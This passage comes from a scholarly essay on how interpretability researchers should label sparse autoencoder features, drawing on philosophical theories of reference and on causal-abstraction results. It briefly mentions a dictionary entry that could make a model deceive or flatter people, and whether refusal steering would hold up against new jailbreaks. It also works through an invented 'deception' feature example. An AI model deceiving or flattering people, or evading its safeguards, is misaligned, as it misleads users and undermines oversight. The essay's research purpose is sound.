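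Lewis's approach would support describing a feature by both its causes and its effects on the output, since a term's place in a theory includes both what causes the thing and what it causes. But describing a feature's effects on the output also describes how the model uses it, which brings in the functional criterion.

### Where automated labelling fails

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers judge the labels of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description. The experts could accept a feature as well explained or choose one of four faults: the descriptions missed a shared spelling or word form, the descriptions missed a shared topic or tone, the feature activated on examples with nothing in common (which Kim and colleagues call noisy activation),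 or two features divided one concept arbitrarily.

One expert found a feature that activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that activated only on "state". Each had an accurate description. The expert had to compare the two to see that the first covered words beginning with "sta" but arbitrarily excluded "state", a fault related to feature absorption.

Noisy features are the nearest thing to "phlogiston" on Lewis's account, because no description fits them. Scores were poor at identifying them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with a rule based on scores, it accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, compared with 67–87% for the experts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scoring, because the rule accepted features with an average score of just 0.35, on measures where guessing gets 0.5. It also relies on the judgement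 of one of the researchers, who decided the correct answers and could consult a language model's opinion.

It is less clear how common noisy features are. In the experts' final totals, 43–46% of features were noisy, but each expert judged only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest, with poor accuracy. Among the features judged by hand, only 18–24% were noisy. Neither range is a good estimate, because the system chose which features the experts saw.

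Agreement with another label doesn't settle whether a label is right either. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction, without seeing any examples. The best version agreed with an existing label for 52–81% of features, depending on the test set. They point out that the existing labels were themselves guesses from activating examples.

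### One label, many features

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a label must also fit its feature better than competing labels do. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected examples, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen text. For strong evidence, the label must hold up against deliberately difficult counterexamples and distinguish its feature from similar ones.

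Labels often fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 yes-or-no questions (log₂ 722). On average, a label gives as much information as 6.65 of those questions, which leaves about seven features (2^2.85) it could describe.

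The usual scores depend only on the label and one feature's activations, so they can't show whether the label fits other features equally well. For example, 101 features could all score well as "plural nouns". McCann proposes taking texts that activate one feature but not a similar one, and texts that do the opposite, and asking a language model to tell them apart using the label. If the label fits both features equally well, the model would do no better than guessing. McCann hasn't yet run this test.

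How much this matters depends on who the theorist is. If the researcher is the theorist, "the plural nouns feature" fails Lewis's condition that exactly one thing fits the description, and an explanation that mentions it could be about any of 101 features. If the model is the theorist, there may be no problem, because many features can refer to the same thing, just as "Cicero" and "Tully" do. Some of the features do seem to differ, since the experts noted that one is active in algebra and another in several languages. Features may also share labels unusually often in this collection, because many of them come from the same small area of grammar.

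### What a perfect score would establish

If a label has perfect precision and recall, the feature activated on every tested case that falls under the concept and on no other tested case. But any concept that differs from this one only on untested cases would score just as well. With 20 untested cases, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, ways to decide which of them belong, and all of them fit the results.

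Researchers can reasonably ignore most of these alternatives, such as "coffee, except in letters to dentists", because they are absurd, but others are serious. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) suggests that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. Pictures of other shiny tubes would help to decide between the two labels, as the edited bird pictures did for spotted breasts, but researchers can only run this test after someone has thought of the alternative.

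Testing every possible case would be enough if a concept were only its extension, the set of things it applies to. Zhang and colleagues define concepts this way, which makes them easy to measure. Freiesleben notes that we can also define a concept by the properties something needs to fall under it, and Räz adds that having the concept of a cat includes knowing that cats are animals and usually have fur. The difference matters for Putnam's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. If every animal with one has the other, a feature that activated on all of them would score perfectly under both labels, and more photographs of living animals would not help us choose between them.

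## The functional test: what the model uses the feature for

The functional criterion labels a feature by what the system uses it for, which can help to choose between two labels that fit the same cases. Suppose a program for vets has a feature that activates on every animal with a heart and a kidney. The program uses it only to decide which animals can safely take a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. If the feature activated on an animal with a heart but no kidneys, the program would wrongly treat the drug as safe for that animal, so "has a kidney" is a better label than "has a heart".

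### Use-based theories of content

Philosophers who developed the idea that content depends on use were thinking mainly of animals. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, a signal's meaning depends on its consumer, the creature or mechanism that acts on it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Someone who looked only at what usually came before a slap might conclude that it meant "noise on the bank".

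Karen Neander gives more weight to the producer, the mechanism that generates the signal, and to what that mechanism evolved to respond to. On this kind of theory, the slap might well be about noises. In a network, a feature's producer is the layers before it and its consumer is the layers after it.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory covers learning as well as evolution. On this theory, an internal state represents a property if it correlates with the property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task. The task has to be something the system does robustly because evolution or learning favoured it, so the system's history still helps determine what the task is.

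Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents something only if the system can exploit the information the state carries about that thing, and doing so enables robust behaviour related to it. Having an effect isn't enough. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that its owner can use only to soak up spilled milk, an effect that doesn't depend on where the map shows the streets. Carrying information isn't enough either, since a map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but people don't use that to navigate. By this standard, a feature doesn't count as a representation just because changing it disrupts the model's writing.

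### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on theories like these to find conditions that researchers can test in a language model. For a given task, part of a network represents a property if

1. its activations carry information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform the task, and
3. the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

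Suppose that BERT, an early Google language model, classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, some part of BERT carries information about parts of speech, BERT uses that information to classify sentences, and that part misrepresented "waltzes" in this sentence.

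A probe can test whether the activations contain the information. To test for use, the researcher removes the information from the activations, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations for this one sentence so that they indicate a noun, and checks whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

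Much of the information a state carries plays no role in what the system does. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things that people often confuse: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system could use, and whether the system does use it. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can act on that information.

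Information can't explain mistakes either. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image left to right will reach left for a cup on the right, even though their visual states carry as much information about where things are as before. They make the mistake because the rest of the brain still uses those states in the old way.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats Harding's third condition as redundant for its purposes, and Yetman leaves it out. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because owning a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. That is a fair demand on a theory, but an experiment can only show how a model uses a feature in the tasks tested. A coffee feature that a model uses to name a favourite drink might have no role when the model answers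 questions about Brazilian exports.

### What the usual methods measure

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers sorts interpretability methods by whether they rely on information or on use. He thinks information is a good guide to what perceptual states represent. Use works better for abstract concepts such as addition, he thinks, but often leaves several interpretations open. Theories of content increasingly appeal to both information and use.

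Causal tracing judges a feature almost entirely by how the model uses it. In the best-known example, the model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", which changed the answer, then restored the originals in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Apart from the end of the network, restoring a middle layer had the most effect. When they altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "Eiffel Tower". The altered layer therefore had some, but not all, of the effects one would expect of a belief about where the tower is.

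Probing detects information in a model's activations, and researchers can check whether the model uses that information by changing the activations. One group trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. They then replaced the pattern for a black piece on a square with the pattern for a white one, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than if the change had only disrupted the network's play, because the effect matches what the activations are supposed to represent.

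Researchers label dictionary entries from the text that activates them, and often check the label by steering. An entry in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it makes the model talk about the bridge constantly. Chalmers is more doubtful about an entry labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the entry may correspond to a tendency in the model rather than something the model represents. Similarly, an entry that makes a model deceive people could be part of how it deceives without representing deception.

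Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each type of evidence can establish. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

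### Good predictors that do little

Researchers often choose which dictionary entries to intervene on by finding those whose activations vary with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this practice on eleven tasks, using one layer from each of four models. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 entries for this task. Switching off the entry it ranked first hardly changed the probability. Switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as switching off the first. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, but the overall figures show the same pattern.

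They compared two ways to predict what an intervention will do. The first fits a line relating the entry's activation to the model's output on ordinary data, and uses the slope. The second uses the gradient, which is calculated from the model itself and gives the output's response to a very small change. For small pushes along an entry's direction, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right. In the median case, the effect it predicted was only 2.8–4.6% as large as the slope implied, depending on the model.

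The slope also predicted the direction of the effect poorly. When switching off an entry changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, while the slope did so in 17–35%. The slope scored so low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

A small example from the paper shows how a perfect predictor can have no effect at all. Suppose that two internal quantities, x₁ and x₂, are always equal on ordinary text, and that the output is

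y = x₂

If a researcher raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ alone, y stays the same, even though a line fitted to x₁ and y has a slope of 1 and so predicts that y will rise by 1. Like the heart and the kidney, x₁ and x₂ always occur together, so only an intervention shows which of them y depends on.

The opposite mistake is common too. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, 29–37% of the selected entries had an estimated effect that the fitted line missed almost completely. In Llama 3.1 it was 4%, but that is one entry out of 23. Nearly all of these entries were inactive at the last token of the prompt, the only place the line used data from, but the model was using them earlier in the sentence.

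In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method ranked the entry with the largest steering effect first. The gradient did so 16 times, the statistical method 3 times and the slope once. For most entries, however, the gradient's predictions broke down when the push was five times the entry's highest observed activation. A small effect also doesn't prove that the model isn't using an entry, because other entries may serve the same function. Still, these results badly weaken the inference from "this feature predicts the answer" to "the model uses this feature to produce the answer".

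### Matching a network to an algorithm

A change in the probability of "Turkish" shows that an entry affects the answer, but not what the entry contributes. The entry could stand for Turkey, for languages, or for the fact that a country's name has just appeared. To find out, researchers can write an algorithm whose steps each have a specific function, then check whether parts of the network perform those functions.

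Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain when such a match succeeds. There must be a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that two routes always lead to the same place:

intervene on the network, run it, translate the result = translate the intervention, run the algorithm with it

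The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed a part.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They replace a value in the network with the value from another input, make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network.

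Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should say yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. Two diamonds and two smiling faces should get a yes, and so should a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not learned it.

An obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, two intermediate variables and one output:

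B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

The matching network is a simplified version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), with weights that the researchers chose by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is the size of the difference and the other is 0. So h₁ + h₂ is the absolute difference within the first pair, d₁, and h₃ + h₄ is the absolute difference within the second, d₂. The remaining layers compute

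y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the network's answer is yes if y is 0.

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The weight on d₁ + d₂ has to be negative. With a weight of +0.99, y would be 1.98 in the last row, and the network would output "no" whenever both pairs were mismatched.

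In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches. The hidden units are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is no. On another input, (0, 0, 0, 1), the hidden units are (0, 0, 0, 1). Copying the values of h₃ and h₄ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Both differences are then 1, y is 0, and the answer changes to yes. This matches the algorithm, in which replacing B₂ = 1 with B₂ = 0 makes B₁ and B₂ equal.

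Units h₃ and h₄ together meet Harding's three conditions for representing whether the second pair of inputs matches. They carry this information, and the output depends on it. They can also misrepresent it. After the swap, they indicate a mismatch although both inputs are 1, and the network answers as if they differed.

Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and the output already have a meaning. If 1 stands for a smile and 0 for a frown, h₃ and h₄ are about whether two faces have the same expression. If the numbers stand for arrows pointing up and down, the same units are about direction. The units play the same role inside the network in both cases. This limits the functional criterion for language models, whose inputs and outputs are tokens. How a model uses a feature may show that the feature is about coffee rather than tea, but leave open whether it is about the drink or writing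 about the drink.

### Where the equality network goes wrong

The network is perfect on inputs of 0 and 1, but its units accept any number. Suppose that both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is yes, and that d₁ is larger than d₂. The network wrongly answers no if y is above 0, which means

d₁ − d₂ > 0.99d₁ + 0.99d₂

0.01d₁ > 1.99d₂

d₁ > 199d₂

By symmetry, it also goes wrong if d₂ is more than 199 times d₁. For example, the input (0, 1, 0.5, 0.504) has differences of 1 and 0.004, and y is about 0.002. The network's answer is no, although neither pair matches.

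Adjusting the weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of −c in place of −0.99, for c between 0 and 1, the network fails when one difference is more than (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the other. Moving c closer to 1 raises this threshold, but at c = 1 the network outputs yes for every input, because |d₁ − d₂| is never more than d₁ + d₂.

The hidden units are accurate even when the answer is wrong, since h₃ + h₄ is exactly 0.004. The later layers treat so small a difference as no difference when the other difference is 1. So information and use suggest different contents for h₃ and h₄. They carry the exact size of the difference, but the later layers use them to judge whether it is negligible compared with the other one. On inputs of 0 and 1, this use can't be distinguished from a test of whether two things are the same.

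One could therefore describe the network as following the simple algorithm with occasional errors, or a more complicated one perfectly. Geiger and colleagues think the simple description may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answers as mistakes to correct.

### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. In one that had learned the equality task from examples, researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of neurons. They succeeded only after rotating the activations, which means describing the same state along a new set of directions. They trained the rotation until the interchange interventions produced the outputs that the algorithm predicted.

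If a map from network to algorithm is flexible enough, such training might succeed whatever the network is doing. The philosophers Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar objection about physical objects. They argued that on a loose enough definition of "implements", almost any object implements any program, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the program's. Chalmers replied in 1996 that the object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the program. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, so it ought to avoid the objection.

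It doesn't, if any map is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that would produce it.
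- The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions and combinations of them. Roughly, it holds because each layer's state still identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network give that output. The map is then computing the algorithm, and the network only has to output the result.

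The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they drop the condition that the network can do the task. In one experiment, the models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in both sentences (Juana and Kristi, then Juana gave it to Kristi) or in the opposite order. Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear maps to look for this variable in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

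Only the larger models had learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect at all sizes when the parameters were still random. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage the researchers tested. On the equality task, a flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% in a small random network.

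Even the flexible maps did not match every algorithm. For one that copies the first object in the equality task and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed at about 50%. The researchers suspect that the maps were still not powerful enough. The theorem therefore guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it. The other results show that researchers can still find many maps they shouldn't want.

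### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This restriction has some support from the largest Pythia model, where a linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as it should if the map finds something the model has learned. Geiger and colleagues add that later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction, and that they know of no case where researchers have found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

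However, small recurrent networks do sometimes represent things non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss these representations. Unrestricted maps, on the other hand, find representations that the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case but say they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the map may also have been computing part of the answer.

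The other reply is that a map must carry over to new cases. Geiger and colleagues accept even a contrived match as an implementation, but they deny that it explains much. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with diamonds and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect her to handle arrows pointing up and down once she can tell them apart. If she can't, the explanation was wrong, or at least too general. They cite similar work on language models, where variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

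This seems the better reply, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how networks represent things. But the new cases have to be different enough from the training data. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences as long as the names were the same as in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

The objection is less serious for a single labelled feature than for a whole algorithm. A dictionary entry is one fixed direction that nobody has trained to make interchange interventions succeed, so it can do little of the computation that the test is meant to find in the model. But a researcher who tries thousands of entries and keeps the one that produces the desired effect has some of the same freedom, and needs to check the choice on new cases. These should vary whatever the label leaves out. For example, a variable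 for the order of two names shouldn't depend on which names they are, so a map that works for Juana and Kristi but fails for other names hasn't found that variable.

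## Combining the tests, with one feature worked through

Almost every discarded scientific term refers to something under a purely causal theory of reference, but almost none do under a purely descriptive one. In 1999 Stathis Psillos combined the two theories in causal descriptivism. Under it, a term refers to a thing only if the thing causes the phenomena scientists used the term to explain and fits the most important part of what they said about it.

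### Psillos's three conditions

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, sets the theory out as three conditions. A term in a theory refers to a thing x if all of them hold:

1. Causal link: scientists use the term to pick out whatever causes certain observed phenomena, and x is such a cause.
2. Satisfaction: x fits the core of the theory's description of that cause.
3. Tracking: the core description captures the properties of x that the theory needs in order to explain the phenomena.

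The core description states what anything must be like to play the same causal role. The theory needs a property if no other property could replace it in the explanation, except one contrived for the purpose.

Each condition narrows the candidates left by the one before. The causal link usually leaves several, the description rules out some of those, and tracking should leave only one. Oxygen meets the causal condition for "phlogiston" because it is among the causes of burning. But it doesn't fit the core description, in which burning releases phlogiston, because burning uses up oxygen. Nothing else meets the conditions either, so the word refers to nothing.

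"Ether" does better. Psillos takes its core description to be a structure that carries light waves at a finite speed and holds their energy on the way. The electromagnetic field fits this description, and these properties explained how light behaves, so "ether" referred to the field. The elastic solids and other mechanisms that physicists imagined don't count against this, since something could carry light without being made that way. Hardin and Rosenberg reached the same conclusion from causal role alone, but Psillos also requires the ether and the field to share important properties.

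At first, Psillos required the core description to give the properties that make a thing the kind of thing it is. This was demanding, because scientists usually name a thing long before they discover those properties. In a later chapter, *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), he accepted other stable properties that identify the thing and help explain its effects.

### Who chooses the core?

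Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that Psillos can use modern physics to choose the core description. We know that the field carries light and isn't a mechanical medium, so we can include carrying light in the core and leave out the mechanics.

Stanford's main objection would hold even if the choice were fair. Maxwell had considered the alternatives and decided that only a material medium could serve as the ether. He argued that energy travelling from one body to another has to be somewhere, and he quoted a remark that only "the inmost substance of material things" can hold it. So Maxwell must have been wrong about the core if Psillos is right about it.

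Other leading scientists made similar mistakes. Lavoisier thought that only a subtle fluid could produce the effects of heat. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann argued that the cells of a body could differ only if each type received a different part of the hereditary material, but nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes and differ in which ones they use. Today's scientists may be equally wrong about which of their beliefs are indispensable. If so, a realist could still claim that "electron" refers, but couldn't tell us which of our beliefs about electrons to trust.

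Rivat also endorses an objection by the philosopher Steven French. Maxwell's ether was mechanical and made of molecules, and French regards these properties as essential to it. Without them, only a short list of properties remains, and very different things could share those. Spacetime with photons in it might fit the list as well as the field does.

Serebrinsky and Borge (2021), in *Términos teóricos y teorías híbridas de la referencia*, argue that the theory doesn't really combine descriptions with causes. If the description is good enough to pick out one thing, the causal condition is unnecessary. If the description is allowed to be incomplete or false, the causes alone determine the reference.

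### Staying within the range of accuracy

Rivat keeps the three-part structure but lets a term refer only to things that one can specify within the theory's range of accuracy, meaning the sizes, energies, temperatures or other conditions over which its predictions have proved correct. If a theory describes a material as a lattice of blocks, and its predictions fail for blocks smaller than a millionth of a metre, then its terms don't refer to blocks that small.

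The discovery of the atomic nucleus shows how this works. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and some bounced off at large angles. Electrons were too light to cause this, so Rutherford inferred that every atom has a small, heavy, charged centre.

The experiment also put a limit on how large this centre could be. A particle with charge 2e that heads straight for a nucleus with charge Ze stops when all its kinetic energy E has turned into electrical potential energy. This happens at a distance of

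r = 2kZe²/E

where k is the constant in Coulomb's law for the force between charges. For gold and a particle of 7.7 million electronvolts, r is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, roughly four times the radius of a gold nucleus. Since the particle gets no closer, it would bounce back in the same way from a point, a ball or a tight cluster of smaller particles.

On Rivat's account, Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" referred to the compact, heavy centre of the atom at this level of detail. It did not refer to individual neutrons, although they were part of the nucleus. Rutherford could also treat the nucleus as a point without changing what the term referred to, because the experiment did not test that part of the description.

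Rivat builds the limit into the first and third conditions. The cause must lie within the range of accuracy, and only the part of the core description that applies within that range helps fix the reference. This reverses Psillos's verdict on "ether". Maxwell's description included fine particles that transmitted light mechanically, at scales nobody could examine, so Rivat concludes that the word referred to nothing. But physicists had good evidence that light behaves as a wave at larger scales, and could refer to light waves.

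"Phlogiston" fails to refer for a similar reason. Chemists had clear evidence that burning involves an exchange of something, but not enough to tell which way it went. They could have referred to a "principle of combustion" if they had left the direction open.

This is a partial answer to Stanford, because scientists can find a theory's range of accuracy without knowing what will replace the theory. In physics they can sometimes even estimate it in advance. Rivat's example is Newton's law for the acceleration of a falling body, with extra terms for whatever the law leaves out:

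g(r) = (GM/r²)(1 + b₁r₀/r + b₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here r is the distance from the earth's centre, M is the earth's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The law might break down at some short distance r₀, and the b's are unknown numbers of around 1. When r is much larger than r₀, all the corrections are tiny, whatever causes them. For the earth, r₀ is about nine millimetres, so the first correction at the surface is around one part in a billion. A new theory of gravity is therefore unlikely to overturn the description of gravity there.

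But Rivat takes the core description as given, so somebody still has to choose it. No such formula exists for a feature's label. If a label is accurate on news articles, we can't tell from the label how accurate it will be on poetry or computer code.

### Instructions instead of a range

In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao (2026) argues that a causal description can be exactly true, and survive a change of theory, if it includes the experimental conditions. Early physicists thought that an electron always has a definite position and momentum. This is false according to quantum mechanics, but a cloud chamber, which shows a particle's path as a trail of droplets, is too coarse to reveal the difference. The old description is therefore true of electrons in a cloud chamber. The physicists needed to know how to build the chamber, but not the range over which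 their theory was accurate.

Hao thinks this also covers cases that Rivat's account can't. Priestley's explanation of why his new gas was so good to breathe was wrong over every range. But he could describe how to make the gas and how it affected candles and mice, so "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas in his experiments. "Phlogiston" still refers to nothing, however carefully one specifies the conditions.

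Hao's conclusion about "phlogiston" is less secure than Hao suggests. Priestley also had instructions for making "inflammable air", and he correctly reported that it turned lead calx into lead. If instructions and correctly described effects are enough to fix what a word refers to, "phlogiston" should have referred to hydrogen whenever Priestley used the word for that gas. Hao could reply that Stahl had already introduced the word for something else, but "dephlogisticated air" also depends on Stahl's meaning.

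Hao also argues that the conditions help to fix a term's reference without becoming part of its meaning. If all the first cloud chambers were in the northern hemisphere, "electron" would still refer to electrons in the southern one. This is reasonable for electrons, which are the same everywhere, but a feature may not play the same role in French text as in English. Researchers should therefore always report a feature's label together with the range in which they have tested it.

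### From terms to features

To apply these accounts to a feature, we can let the feature take the place of the scientific term. Its possible referents are properties of the text, such as being about coffee, and the label supplies the description. The phenomena to explain are the feature's activations and their effects on the rest of the model. If the feature is a real unit of the model, the conditions then become a series of checks:

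1. Before testing, write down what the label requires, which rival labels are plausible and which phenomena the label should explain.
2. For the causal link, edit passages so that the labelled property changes and as little else as possible does, then see whether the activation changes.
3. For satisfaction, measure the precision and recall of the label and its rivals, using plenty of cases on which they disagree.
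4. For tracking, swap the feature's value between inputs. The model's behaviour should change as the label predicts, and no rival should predict the changes equally well.
5. State the tested range with the label: the model, the kind of text and the tasks.

The first check guards against Stanford's objection, because researchers who have written down the core can't quietly change it after they see the results. The objection by Serebrinsky and Borge has less force for features than for scientific terms, because the second and third checks are separate experiments and can disagree. A label like "spotted breast" can fit a bird feature well even when the feature is responding to thrushes.

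### A feature labelled "deception"

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A language model reads 1,000 short English passages in which somebody makes a claim. Each passage reveals whether the claim was true and whether the speaker meant to mislead. The researchers decide in advance that "deception" requires an intention to mislead, which makes 200 of the passages deceptive. A feature labelled "deception" activates on 240 passages, of which 180 are deceptive:

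precision = 180/240 = 0.75

recall = 180/200 = 0.90

These scores are respectable, and a researcher with no other label in mind might accept them. But the rival label "someone says something false" fits 250 passages, and the feature activates on 230 of those:

precision = 230/240 ≈ 0.96

recall = 230/250 = 0.92

To see where the labels differ, suppose that the passages divide up as follows.

| Type of passage | Example | Number | Feature active |
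|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Anna says her car has never been in a crash, knowing that it has | 180 | 175 |
| Honest mistake | Anna says the same, not knowing that her brother crashed it | 70 | 55 |
| Misleading truth | Anna says that she has never crashed the car, and hopes the buyer won't ask about her brother | 20 | 5 |
| Sincere truth | Anna says the car has never been in a crash, and she is right | 730 | 5 |

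The labels make different predictions only for the 90 honest mistakes and misleading truths. "Someone says something false" correctly predicts the feature's response to 70 of these, and "deception" to the other 20. If the researchers had tested only lies and sincere truths, the feature would have activated on 180 passages, including 175 of the 180 lies. "Deception" would then have had a precision and recall of 0.97, the same as "someone says something false."

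Applying the causal criterion to the model's training doesn't settle whether the feature tracks falsehood or deception. Lies are both false and deceptive, so any lies in the training text could have shaped the feature through either property. Edited passages are more useful. Changing one sentence so that Anna doesn't know about the crash turns her lie into an honest mistake. Changing another so that there was no crash, although Anna believes there was one, makes her claim true without changing her intention. If the feature usually stays active after the first edit and usually switches off after the second, its activation depends on whether the claim is false, not on what Anna intends.

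Under the descriptive criterion, the rival label also wins. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.94, compared with 0.82 for "deception".

For the functional criterion, the researchers pair lies with sincere truths on the same subjects. They give the model one passage from a pair, replace the feature's value with its value on the other passage, and ask two questions. The swap changes the answer to "was it false?" in 88% of pairs and the answer to "was it meant to mislead?" in 12%. The right answer to each question differs between the two passages in every pair, so if the model relied on the feature for both questions, the swap should have changed both answers. The result also shows that the swap doesn't just push the model towards saying yes or no.

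The 12% is weaker evidence than the 88%, because the model might judge intentions from several features, and changing one might not change the answer. But the 12% is consistent with the other results. The feature refers to false statements, and "deception" is the wrong label. The 55 honest mistakes that activate it are therefore correct activations, and its errors are the 10 true claims that activate it and the 20 false ones that don't.

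Someone defending the original label could say that intention was never essential to deception, just as Psillos argues that a mechanical nature was never essential to the ether. French's reply to Psillos applies here too. Deception without the intention to mislead is just saying something false, which is a different concept. The researchers had also specified at the start that the label required intention.

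Even the better label may be too broad. In every test passage with a false claim, another part of the text shows that the claim is false, so the feature might respond only to claims that the rest of the passage contradicts. These tests can't rule that out. A label limited to what was tested would be "a claim that the passage shows to be false, in short English passages about other people". The results don't cover a false statement on its own, such as "Paris is in Spain", or false statements by the model itself. To check whether the feature depends on the contradiction, the researchers would need only some passages with false claims that nothing else in the text contradicts.

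### When the criteria disagree

Suppose swapping the feature's value changes the answer to "was it false?" in only 12% of pairs instead of 88%. The feature still activates on the same passages and responds to the edits in the same way, but it has little effect on either answer.

| Account | What the feature refers to |
|---|---|
| Causal, judged by training | False statements or deception |
| Causal, judged by edits to the text | False statements |
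| Descriptive | False statements |
| Functional | Neither, as far as these two questions show |
| Psillos | False statements if the label has to explain only the activations, but neither if it also has to explain the answers |
| Rivat | False statements, but only as an account of what activates the feature |
| Hao | False statements if the researchers introduced the label for what activates the feature, but neither if they introduced it for what changes the answers |

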